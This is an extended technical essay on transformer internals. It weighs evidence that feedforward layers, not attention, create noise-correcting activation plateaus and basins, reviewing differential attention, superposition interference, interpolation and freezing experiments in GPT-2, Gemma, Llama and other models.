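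In a separate set of models with 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers narrowed the feedforward layers to make room for the gate, and perplexity still fell, from 7.499 to 7.404. This could mean that the gate took over some cleaning from the feedforward layers, but the result would look the same if the gate had merely made training easier. The feedforward layers in this study also seem to do more than clean, since the researchers traced extremely large activation values, which can make training unstable, mainly to the output of early feedforward layers.

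### Subtracting one attention pattern from another

*Differential Transformer* (2024) targets the leak itself. Each head computes two attention patterns and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first:

$$\left(\mathrm{softmax}(Q_1K_1^\top/\sqrt{d}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(Q_2K_2^\top/\sqrt{d})\right)V$$

The model learns $\lambda$ during training. In the 100-token case, suppose the second pattern gives every token a weight of 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The relevant token keeps a weight of 0.596, but the total weight on the other 99 falls from 0.40 to 0.004. The subtraction works this well only because both patterns distribute weight across those 99 tokens in the same way.

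In the original experiments, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 11 billion. The design did particularly well on tasks with many distractors. In one test, the models had to find two cities' "magic numbers" in a text of about 4,000 tokens that contained six sentences, each giving the number for a different city. The differential model was right 85 percent of the time, against 55 percent for the ordinary one. When the answer was at the end of the text, the differential model put 0.40 of its attention on the answer and 0.01 on irrelevant text, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for the ordinary model.

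These results are good evidence that attention to irrelevant text can hurt retrieval, but they don't show that cancelling noise explains the general improvement. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, differential attention reduced the loss from 3.087 to 3.062. Without a step that normalises each head's output, its loss was 3.122, which is worse than the ordinary model's. *Differential Transformer* attributes the higher loss to unstable training.

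Later comparisons found smaller benefits. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks. Differential attention scored 47.6 percent and ordinary attention 47.2. Their own design scored 48.9. It averages several sets of scores before applying the softmax, so it evens out random fluctuations without ever making a weight negative. But in smaller models, using it only in the lower half of the layers gave 39.0 percent, below the 39.8 of ordinary attention. The researchers concluded that not all attention noise needs cancelling. (They use the term mainly for attention to punctuation and special tokens, which earlier work had found useful for performance.)

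Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained a differential model to examine how it works. Its two attention patterns were most alike on unimportant tokens, as the cancelling account requires. However, except in the lowest layers, the combined pattern had fewer weights near zero than ordinary attention, whereas cancelling should produce more. Many of the weights were negative. Kong and colleagues attribute differential attention's success to these negative weights, which let a head subtract a token's content, and to less duplication between heads and easier optimisation. *NDT* (2026), on sentiment analysis, also questions the cancelling account and suggests that the patterns specialise in different aspects of the text.

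Kong and colleagues then added a related subtraction to existing models, applying it to the output of selected heads rather than to the attention weights. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the average over 11 benchmarks rose from 60.2 to 64.2, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached at most 61.9. Nearly all of the advantage comes from one benchmark, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. On the other ten, the method and the better fine-tuning methods all average about 64.3. This extension adds little support for noise cancelling.

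### Crowded channels between heads

Retrieval can also fail because heads pass information to each other through very few dimensions. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies heads in GPT-2 small that reduce a later head's attention to words it should not copy, such as "John" after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Each of these heads sends its signal mostly along one direction of the residual stream.

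The researchers tested how many items this system can handle. Their prompts list several objects and then repeat all but one, and the model has to name the missing object. Three directions form a space whose different regions make the later head attend to different positions in the list. The regions shrink as the list gets longer and begin to break up at around nine or ten objects. Accuracy was 64 percent for three objects and fell for longer lists.

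When Merullo and colleagues set the signal to a value in the region for the correct object, accuracy rose to 86 percent for three objects. For eight objects it reached about 51 percent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This shows that errors in a crowded channel cause some of the failures, but because the intervention relied on knowing the right answer, it doesn't show that the model could correct its own signal. These errors are not a leak in the sense of the calculation above, since the heads may read the right tokens and still fail to indicate clearly enough which object is missing. The example also shows attention heads suppressing wrong answers, which the feedforward layers would do under the conjecture.

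### Interference from superposition

Superposition produces noise even if attention works perfectly. In a space with $d$ dimensions, two random unit vectors have an overlap of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with some other feature add up to a false reading of typical size

$$\sqrt{100/d}$$

This is about 0.36 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small and 0.16 in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose 10,000 stored features are inactive, and a later layer treats a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. By a normal approximation, about 830 of them would appear active in 768 dimensions and about 7 in 4,096.

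If the unwanted parts of activations are mostly random, attention adds far less noise than superposition does. A random leak vector of length 0.04 changes the reading of a given feature by about 0.0014 in 768 dimensions. Even if all 144 heads of GPT-2 small added such a leak, the typical total would be about 0.02. Attention can add comparable noise only where many tokens leak the same thing.

A trained network does contain harmful interference. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calculates the direct effect of every token on every prediction in a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions. After "IN", the direct effect was largest for "utions", though it never follows "IN" in the training data. Interference like this did little harm to the final prediction because other parts of the model outweighed it. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE",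 the direct path from the token, the attention layer and the feedforward layer each gave their highest score to a different wrong ending. But all three also gave the correct "E" a fairly high score, and their combined scores put "E" first even though no single layer had removed the interference.

Adding up votes works at the end of the network, but a long computation has to use intermediate results. If each of ten layers passes on the errors it receives and adds an independent error of 0.16, the total error reaches about 0.49. A feature that should read 0 then exceeds 0.5 about 16 percent of the time. Linear operations can't reliably prevent this, because a space can't hold more features than dimensions without some overlap. The network needs a threshold, and two ReLU neurons are enough to build one for a single feature with the reading $x$:

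$$R(2x - 0.5) - R(2x - 1.5)$$

Any reading below 0.25 becomes 0 and any reading above 0.75 becomes 1. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the differences between readings double. This creates two attractor basins like those in the earlier four-neuron example, but here training favors them because of the interference.

A pair of neurons for every feature would defeat the purpose of superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs networks that compute many logical combinations of features with shared neurons. Error-correcting layers keep errors from building up with depth, which lets a network of width $d$ imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This proves that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. Researchers can test for this kind of correction in a trained network, because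 such a network should resist random disturbances more strongly than changes along its feature directions.

The estimates above also assume that errors are independent. In 4,096 dimensions a typical overlap is 0.0156, and 100 such overlaps with the same sign would add up to 1.56, instead of the 0.16 expected if they were independent. ReLU outputs are never negative, so features that share neurons can easily overlap in the same direction. Subtracting a constant would remove the average error, but not its variation from one input to another.

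Simple thresholds in the feedforward layers would have a similar problem with the leak from attention, because they would remove the part that hardly matters but keep most of the rest. If only one of the 99 irrelevant tokens writes a feature, the feature arrives at a strength of 0.004 and the threshold removes it. If all of them write it, it arrives at 0.40 and gets through, whether it is helpful context or a shared distraction.

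### Attention as the layer that merges

A rival view reverses the roles. The reader who brought up Hopfield networks in the LessWrong thread had a precise mathematical connection to point to. Such a network stores patterns $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and repeatedly moves a state $q$ towards the stored pattern that resembles it most. Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, showed that a modern version has the update

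$$q' = \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j(\beta\, x_j \cdot q)\, x_j$$

This has the form of attention, with the stored patterns as both keys and values. The number $\beta$ determines how strongly the update favours the best match.

With stored patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and $\beta = 8$, attention moves the states (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1) to about (0.96, 0.04) and (0.998, 0.002). The distance between them falls from 0.28 to 0.05. Attention can therefore bring different inputs close together without any feedforward layer.

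But a head adds the retrieved vector to the old state, which in this example increases the distance between the states to about 0.34. The head, like a feedforward layer, would have to subtract some of the original difference to bring the states together. In the Einstein case, the patterns available to attention come from the current prompt, and neither prompt contains the name "Albert Einstein", so the association has to come from the model's weights, for instance from the key-value memories in its feedforward layers.

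Rank collapse, in which the activations at all positions of a prompt become alike, is the other reason to suspect attention. If two positions hold the vectors $u$ and $v$, and an attention layer replaces each vector with 0.6 of itself plus 0.4 of the other, their difference shrinks from $u - v$ to $0.2(u - v)$. After five such layers, only 0.03 percent of the difference remains. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* that a stack of attention layers without a residual stream or feedforward layers makes all positions approach the same vector extremely quickly. As the positions become more alike, their attention scores do too, so the averaging becomes more even and the collapse speeds up.

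The residual stream does the most to prevent this collapse. In the example, adding the old vectors back means each layer reduces the difference between the two positions, relative to what they share, to 60 percent instead of 20 percent. Feedforward layers can slow the collapse further by increasing the distances between vectors. So in this setting attention merges vectors and the feedforward layers help keep them apart, the opposite of what the commenter proposed. Some collapse still seems to remain in practical models. Kobyzev and colleagues measured it in upper layers and found that their averaging design reduced it more than differential attention did, which may be another reason for the design's higher scores.

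However, rank collapse concerns different positions in one prompt, while the conjecture concerns different prompts at the same position. The vectors at all positions in the wacky-hair prompt could approach one vector, and those in the relativity prompt could approach another that is still far from the first.

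## Interpolation experiments that trace insensitivity to the feedforward layers

If feedforward layers create attractor basins, moderate changes to an activation should have little effect on a trained model's output. Researchers can test this by changing an activation early in the network and measuring how much the output changes. A range of changes that barely affects the later layers is called an activation plateau.

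Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for plateaus because a network in superposition would need some way to suppress interference. They ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text, changed the activation at the last position after the first of the 12 blocks, and let the remaining blocks run as usual. They measured how much the predictions changed using the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical.

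The researchers started from real activations and from random vectors, which didn't come from any text but were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. They then rotated each vector in random directions without changing its length. The prediction barely changed for real activations until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but for random vectors it changed from the start.

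Rotating an activation of length $r$ by 40 degrees moves it a distance of $2r\sin(20^\circ)$, or about $0.68r$. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) studies the same point in the same model and gives a typical activation length of about 56. The rotation therefore moves the activation by about 38, almost as far as the average distance to the activation of an unrelated prompt, which is about 40. If changes of that size had little effect in every direction, the model would make nearly the same prediction for many unrelated prompts. So the plateau probably extends much further in random directions than in the directions that lead to other prompts.

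### Slow change and the choice of measure

The KL divergence makes plateaus look flatter than they are. Suppose a model assigns probability 1/2 to each of two tokens, and a change to an activation raises the logit of one of them by $t$. For small $t$, the KL divergence is about $t^2/8$, so its curve starts flat even if the logit rises at a constant rate. A shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00125, while a shift of 1 gives 0.12, about a hundred times as much.

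Giglemiani and colleagues found such step-like curves even when they changed the activation just before the model turns it into logits. When they changed an early activation and measured the ordinary distance between final-layer activations, the distance grew slowly and at a constant rate from the start, then steeply. The output therefore still changes within a plateau, but slowly.

The choice of measure doesn't explain why real and random starting points differ, though. Giglemiani and colleagues made 1,000 perturbations from each kind of starting point and recorded how large each had to be to move the final activation by 20 units. Real activations generally needed larger perturbations than random ones. In the comments on his post, Heimersheim also reported a quick check in which he perturbed the 12th layer instead of the second and the difference disappeared, so it seems to develop between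 those layers.

Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial activations out of features from a sparse autoencoder. The best version imitated a real activation in the strengths of its features, how rarely they occur and the angles between them, but its plateaus were about as weak as those of random vectors. Real activations passed through the same autoencoder kept their plateaus, so the autoencoder's errors do not explain the weak plateaus. The model's tolerance apparently depends on features appearing in the combinations found in text.

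A commenter named Lawrence thought that any working model should have plateaus. Slightly different prompts with the same correct answer, such as one exam question after different sets of worked examples, produce slightly different activations. A model that answers correctly must tolerate those differences, with or without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the plateaus don't show superposition, but replied that the objection explains only why a model should be insensitive, not how it achieves this.

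### The weakened evidence for sensitive directions

A second result from the first study would have been more informative about the mechanism. If a network uses thresholds to suppress interference, a change concentrated in a few features should pass a threshold sooner than an equally large change spread over many. Heimersheim and Mendel used the direction towards another prompt's activation as a stand-in for a change in a few features. Moving the activation in that direction did change the output sooner than moving it towards a random vector.

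The trouble is that both movements also take away part of the starting activation. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way to a target, the activation is

$$x_{base} + \alpha(x_{target} - x_{base}) = (1 - \alpha)\,x_{base} + \alpha\,x_{target}$$

Halfway from the original activation to another one, everything the model represented about the original prompt is at half strength. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore used the difference between two other activations, $x_1 - x_2$, which leaves the original at full strength. They averaged over about 2 million tokens, this time perturbing the input of layer 6. These difference directions had less effect than directions toward another activation, and it hardly mattered whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ were real or random.

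The directions of single autoencoder features didn't restore support for the result. Some types affected the output more than the new random baseline and others less, depending on the autoencoder. After this work, Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in the sensitive directions. He didn't withdraw the plateau result in the note, and the flaw affects that result less because the comparison removes part of both the real and the random starting points.

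### From one prompt to another

A basin also needs a border. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, looked for borders by moving in a straight line from one real activation to another. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* gives the full method. Let $A$ and $B$ be the activations of two prompts after the first layer, at the last position. Let $F_A(X)$ be the final-layer activation when the model runs on the first prompt with $X$ in place of $A$. The researchers measured

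$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F_A(A) - F_A(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They did this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using two OLMo models and three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

One hand-written pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The typical curve stayed low at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off, so for most of the path the output stayed close to what the model gives at one end or the other. Janiak and colleagues call the areas on either side of the jump stable regions. In GPT-2 small, Giglemiani and colleagues found that the steepest point came on average 52 percent of the way to another prompt's activation, but 65 percent of the way to a random vector. They suggest that the model treats another prompt's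 activation as noise when it makes up no more than about 30 percent of the mix.

Training creates the jumps, since the curves were nearly straight in randomly initialised models and became steeper as training went on. The steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one, and larger models generally had steeper curves. The maximum slope of each pair, measured separately, also increased, so the median curve did not steepen merely because the jumps of different pairs had moved to the same place.

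*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* also coloured each point on a plane through three real activations according to which of the three activations' outputs its own output resembled. At the start of OLMo-7B's training, the colours blended smoothly. After 2.75 trillion tokens, the plane consisted mostly of solid patches with sharp borders, and in some pictures a patch seemed to have split during training. The paper proposed that training both makes predictions within a region more alike and divides regions as the model learns subtler distinctions, a process that works against merging.

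The borders don't come from single neurons switching on or off. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B alone, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign between the two ends of a path, but the output typically jumped only once. The jump still appeared, though smoother, when the researchers started interpolating after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception. Basins may therefore not be necessary for a language model to work well, although something about Gemma's activations could be hiding them from this method.

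### Straight curves and similar prompts

The curves were nearly straight for similar prompts, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". Janiak and colleagues interpret the lack of a jump as a sign that both activations lie in the same stable region.

However, the published curves show $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, the distance divided by its value at the end of the path. Every curve therefore starts at 0 and ends at 1, however close the two outputs are. For example, the earlier one-dimensional layer with a slope of −0.99 moves the inputs 0.7 and 1.3 to 1.002 and 1.008, which brings them a hundred times closer together. A layer that does nothing leaves them where they are. Both layers produce the same straight line from 0 to 1, because dividing by $d(1)$ removes the difference in scale.

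So both a strongly contracting basin and no contraction would produce a straight curve. To tell the two cases apart, one would compare $d(1)$ itself with the original distance between $A$ and $B$, allowing for the general growth of activations through the network.

It is also doubtful whether the regions correspond to meaning. When Janiak and colleagues sorted the book passages by maximum slope, pairs with almost straight curves consistently had the same last token, whatever came before it. One such pair was "I scattered them among the heathen, and" and a passage ending in "my children, and". Pairs with very steep curves had different last tokens. After a single layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mostly on the token there, so it differs little between two passages that both end in "and". The hand-written pairs are better evidence for meaning because their last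 tokens differ, but only three of them are similar pairs. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because these models distinguish similar prompts more precisely.

The method has a similar problem when the prompts are unrelated. Interpolation changes only the last position, so later attention layers still use the rest of the first prompt. At $\alpha = 1$, the model therefore processes the end of the second prompt in the context of the first. In the commenter's example, the wacky-hair prompt ends in "is called" and the relativity prompt in "by". Interpolating between them would mostly test the effect of replacing "called" with "by" after the description of the hair. It would provide little evidence about whether the two descriptions converge.

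### Freezing one kind of layer

None of these experiments separates the feedforward layers from the rest of the network. In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim did so in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks. Their prompts, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", differed only in the last token, so the end of the path was exactly the second prompt. They also moved along an arc instead of a straight line, which kept the activations in between from becoming unusually short. For an output $x$ on the path between the outputs $a$ and $b$ of the two prompts, they computed

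$$\frac{\lVert x - a \rVert}{\lVert x - a \rVert + \lVert x - b \rVert}$$

This is 0 at the first prompt's output and 1 at the second's. Some pairs gave fairly straight curves and others gave plateaus. The plateaus formed gradually, as each layer flattened the ends of the curve a little more and steepened the middle. Their sharpness depended mainly on the number of layers between the change and the measurement, although early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

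The researchers then replaced the output of every attention layer with its average over the path, so that it no longer varied. The plateaus hardly changed. When they averaged the feedforward outputs instead, the plateaus disappeared completely.

Layer normalisation could also have helped to create the jump. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.71, so rescaling it to length 1 stretches it, and any small differences around it, by a factor of 1.41. The activations in GPT-2 Large did get shorter near the border. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore repeated the basic experiment on a version of the model in which other researchers had replaced normalisation with a linear operation. The curves were almost the same, so the plateaus don't require normalisation. However, that version started from the ordinary model's weights and needed further training, so its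 other layers may have taken over the role of normalisation.

### How small differences compound

The researchers computed the Jacobian of each feedforward layer at every step along the path and measured its size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This size peaked near the border, where the layers respond most strongly to small changes. A given change in the input also switched more neurons on or off there.

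The effects of successive layers multiply. If attention stays fixed and $J_k$ is the Jacobian of feedforward layer $k$, including any normalisation before it, a small change to the activation grows or shrinks by the product

$$(I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)$$

Suppose that, in one dimension, each of 35 layers multiplies differences by 1.1 near the border and by 0.9 elsewhere. A small difference at the border then grows about 28-fold, while one elsewhere shrinks to 2.5 percent of its size, even though each layer changes a difference by only 10 percent. Points that start just beside the border also move away from it, so fewer remain in the sensitive area after each layer, which makes the jump look narrower in deeper layers.

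The measurements support the first half of this example better than the second. Shinkle and Heimersheim explain the plateaus by saying that where the layer's Jacobian $J$ is small, different inputs get very similar outputs. This is true of the vectors the layer writes, but adding equal vectors to two activations doesn't change the distance between them. To bring the activations much closer together, $J$ must be close to −1 in the direction of their difference, which is not a small value.

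A plateau can appear without any contraction. Suppose a layer adds −9 to every number below −0.1 and 9 to every number above 0.1, and its output rises linearly in between. It moves −1 to −10, −0.5 to −9.5 and 1 to 10. The first two numbers are 0.5 apart both before and after the layer. On a path from −1 to 1, the point −0.5 is a quarter of the way along, but its output has covered only 2.5 percent of the distance from −10 to 10. The relative curve is nearly flat, jumps, and is nearly flat again only because the layer has pushed the two sides apart.

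One could call this relative contraction, because later layers receive a rescaled activation, and a difference of 0.5 matters less between vectors of length 10 than between vectors of length 1. But the mechanism differs from the one in the comment, where the feedforward layers remove differences.

### The test proposed in 2024

The freezing experiment resembles the derivative test in the September 2024 comment, but Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the layers at an average over the whole path, not at their original values, and they looked at the shape of the curve over large changes. Their separate Jacobian measurement is closer to the proposal, but it discards the sign that the proposal depends on. For one layer in one dimension, three values of $J$ give these results:

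| $J$ | Size of $J$ | Normal derivative, $1 + J$ | Logarithm of frozen over normal derivative | Effect on small differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 | Shrinks them |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.64 | Enlarges them |

The first and last rows have the same size of $J$, although one layer damps changes and the other amplifies them. The Jacobian peaks and the jump in the output fit the large negative value that the commenter predicted at the border. The commenter also predicted positive values on either side, which would show basins pulling activations together, but this remains open. The summary also mixes all directions, as Shinkle and Heimersheim note, whereas only the direction of the path matters for the curve.

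### How much the freezing test establishes

One reader of the October 2025 post thought the result was obvious because sharp bends have to come from a nonlinear part of the network. This is partly right, since freezing the feedforward layers removes most of the nonlinear processing at the last position, which makes a straighter curve nearly guaranteed.

The reply in the thread was that attention could have produced plateaus too. If the difference between two tokens' attention scores rises evenly from −5 to 5, the weight on the second token rises from 0.7 to 99.3 percent, but most of that increase, from 7.6 to 92.4 percent, happens in the middle half of the range. A head that copies different content from the two tokens would turn this into a curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The more informative result is therefore that the plateaus remained when attention was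 frozen. A nonlinear layer doesn't automatically create plateaus either, since the untrained models of Janiak and colleagues also had feedforward layers and gave nearly straight curves.

However, the experimental design favours the feedforward layers, because the two prompts differ only at the last position and attention has nothing different to bring in from earlier ones. In the Einstein case, the distinguishing words come earlier, and attention has to carry their content to the last position. Freezing attention at an average in that case would blend the two descriptions before the feedforward layers could process them separately. The experiment shows that feedforward layers sharpen a difference already present at a position, but it doesn't test how they treat different clues that attention has collected.

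Shinkle and Heimersheim also illustrate their findings with example pairs and give no average over a large sample, so it is hard to say how often freezing attention would matter. The model dates from 2019. Janiak and colleagues found similar jumps in newer and larger models, but they didn't test which layers produce them. Gemma was an exception, so newer models may not all work the same way.

Ordinary text may also never produce the activations in the middle of a path, so the jump could be an accident of how the model handles inputs unlike its training data. Heimersheim and Mendel raised a similar possibility, that their results may mostly show GPT-2 behaving strangely on unusual inputs. The flat ends of the curves are safer evidence than the jump, because activations close to a real one are more likely to resemble the activations that slightly different prompts produce.

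A wide plateau around one real activation may still contain no activations from other relevant prompts. The wacky-hair prompt and the relativity prompt could lie on separate plateaus that both lead to "Albert Einstein". The dissimilar pairs in these experiments also appear to lie on separate plateaus, but their predictions differ. To find a shared basin, researchers would have to choose prompts with different wording and the same answer, run each in its own context, and check whether the unnormalized distance between their activations shrinks as they pass through the feedforward layers.

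## Error correction and attracting basins in larger models

If a model corrects the interference that comes from superposition, a random disturbance should affect it less than an equally large change along one of its features. The earlier evidence for this in GPT-2 small is now much weaker, because the changes that seemed to follow features also removed part of the original activation. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the prediction with changes along one candidate feature and changes along a mixture of two. At any given size, both kinds of change preserve the same share of the original activation.

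### Single features and mixtures of two

The main candidates were contrastive directions. For gender, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between the two prompts in at least 30 pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these directions, covering concepts like wealth and verb tense as well as natural and programming languages. In Gemma-2-9B, they rotated the last position's activation at layer 2 towards one of these directions, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They counted the plateau as broken once the movement passed a threshold, which they set separately for each pair of directions so that both could reach it.

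Next they rotated the activation towards mixtures of two directions, such as wealth and gender. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two parts of a mixed change, each measured in units of the change that breaks the plateau on its own. The mixtures that only just break the plateau lie close to the curve

$$|x|^p + |y|^p = 1$$

and the researchers chose the exponent $p$ that fits best. If $p$ is 2, the curve is part of a circle. Only the total size of the change matters then, and the model treats the two directions no differently from their mixtures. If $p$ is very large, each direction has its own threshold, and a mixture breaks the plateau only when one of its parts would have done so alone. An even mixture has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a change along a single direction:

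| Exponent $p$ | Size of an even mixture that breaks the plateau |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| Infinite | 1.41 |

Superposition requires an exponent above 2. With $p = 2$, the model's response has at most as many independent sensitivities as the activation has dimensions, so it can't single out a larger number of features. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, including three kinds of direction that shouldn't be features:

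| Kind of direction | Median $p$ | Mean $p$, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) |
| Most active sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) |
| MELBO, found by searching for a large effect on later layers | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) |
| Averaged differences between unrelated prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) |
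| PCA, along which activations vary most | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) |

The contrastive result held in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) and when the researchers changed the layers, threshold, measure or source of the texts. The median exponents ranged from 2.11 to 2.50. As the researchers turned the contrastive directions in Gemma towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

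Gemma has plateaus, although Janiak and colleagues found no jumps in Gemma models. They used straight paths, which shorten the activations between the endpoints and may have hidden the plateaus, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

### How much an exponent of 2.3 shows

An even mixture of two contrastive directions needs to be only about 5 percent larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect. So the model treats the two cases differently, but if this is error correction, it is mild for two features. The exponent also leaves out how sensitive the model is to each direction. Those sensitivities varied by a factor of up to about 70 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured them by the KL divergence of the predictions.

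The true features could have a higher exponent than the candidates. To measure how much a poor candidate lowers the exponent, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a small network that removes noise from its input and has 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as neurons. They knew this network's features exactly, so they could rotate the test directions away from the features by a known amount. The true features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, about the same as the contrastive directions in the language models.

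This shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers fixed the small network's weights at random instead of training them, and adjusted only two scaling factors. Each neuron also applies the cube of tanh, which suppresses small inputs far more than large ones. Even in this network, a random direction, which mixes thousands of features, had to be only about 1.4 times as large as a single feature to have the same effect.

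The comparison with directions that aren't features comes only from Gemma, so we don't know whether random directions would give an exponent of 2 in the other five models. A high exponent also doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

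They also consider that real activations may lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension than the space around them, and that later layers may return a disturbed activation to that surface. This explanation doesn't rely on features being fixed directions. Either explanation would fit the commenter's idea that the model removes noise. But attention and the feedforward layers respond together in the experiment, so it can't show which of them removes the noise.

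### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for basins in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Their probe moves an activation $x$ around a circle centred on the origin:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the direction of $x$, and $u$ is a direction perpendicular to it. The activation is at $\theta = 0$, and every point on the circle has the same length as the activation, as on the arc in the GPT-2 Large experiment. The researchers pass the whole circle through one or more blocks and measure how fast the output moves as $\theta$ changes. The blocks pack neighbouring points together where the speed is low and spread them out where it is high.

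In some experiments, the researchers removed all but two positions of the prompt, one of which held a token that marks the start of the text. Attention then has little information to draw on, so the feedforward layers do most of the processing. This separates the feedforward layers from attention less cleanly than the freezing test in GPT-2 Large, because attention can still use information from the two remaining positions.

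The main comparison is between natural activations, which come from random positions in real text, and synthetic ones. The researchers drew some synthetic activations from a normal distribution matched to the natural ones, like the random vectors in the GPT-2 small experiments. They made others by shuffling each entry separately between natural activations.

On a circle through two natural activations, the speed was low around each of them and high in between. Between two synthetic activations there was usually no such barrier, so the height of the barrier distinguishes natural pairs from synthetic ones. Finlayson and colleagues measure how well it does this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair (0.5 is chance). In a fresh set of 128 pairs, the AUROC ranged from 0.938 to 0.996 across the three models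 and both kinds of synthetic activation. The speed profile of a single layer showed no clear difference between natural and synthetic pairs, so the barriers seem to build up over several layers, as the plateaus in GPT-2 Large did.

An invented case shows what this does to distances. Suppose that two activations are 80 degrees apart. The blocks halve distances within 20 degrees of each activation and double them in the 40 degrees between. A disturbance of 5 degrees around either activation shrinks to 2.5, while the path from one activation to the other grows from 80 degrees to

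$$0.5 \cdot 40 + 2 \cdot 40 = 100$$

So differences shrink around each natural activation but grow between natural activations. Such a model would correct errors and still keep distinct inputs apart, perhaps even better than a model without basins. In the comparison, the pairs that shared a basin were synthetic and didn't come from any text.

The study does not establish an effect as strong as the halving in this example. Points come closer together only where the speed is below the length of $x$, and Finlayson and colleagues mainly compare speeds in different regions of the same circle. Disturbances might therefore shrink only relative to the other distances, as with the plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

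Their natural pairs also come from random positions in unrelated documents. These positions usually need different predictions, so separating them helps the model predict correctly. The researchers expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts. The experiment doesn't cover a third case, that of the two Einstein prompts, which have different contexts but the same answer.

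### Recovery after a disturbance

Basins should also pull in activations that start outside them. Finlayson and colleagues found some evidence of this in the lengths of activations. Natural activations generally get longer from layer to layer. Synthetic ones often got shorter at first, which happens only if the layers add vectors that partly oppose what is already in the residual stream. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is very unlikely by chance. After more layers, the synthetic activations began to grow at nearly the natural rate. The researchers interpret this as a gradual return to the region of natural activations. Such a return would correct the activations, but not necessarily restore any particular original.

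Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, disturbed activations much more strongly. They reduced the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to the two dimensions that capture most of its variation over many texts and all layers. Then they replaced the activation for one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", with points from a grid in this plane and followed the path through the later layers. The paths returned close to the original one after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23 of 32, but often ended far from it after replacements at layer 0 or 31. Recovery was therefore best in the middle layers, although the abstract locates the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers.

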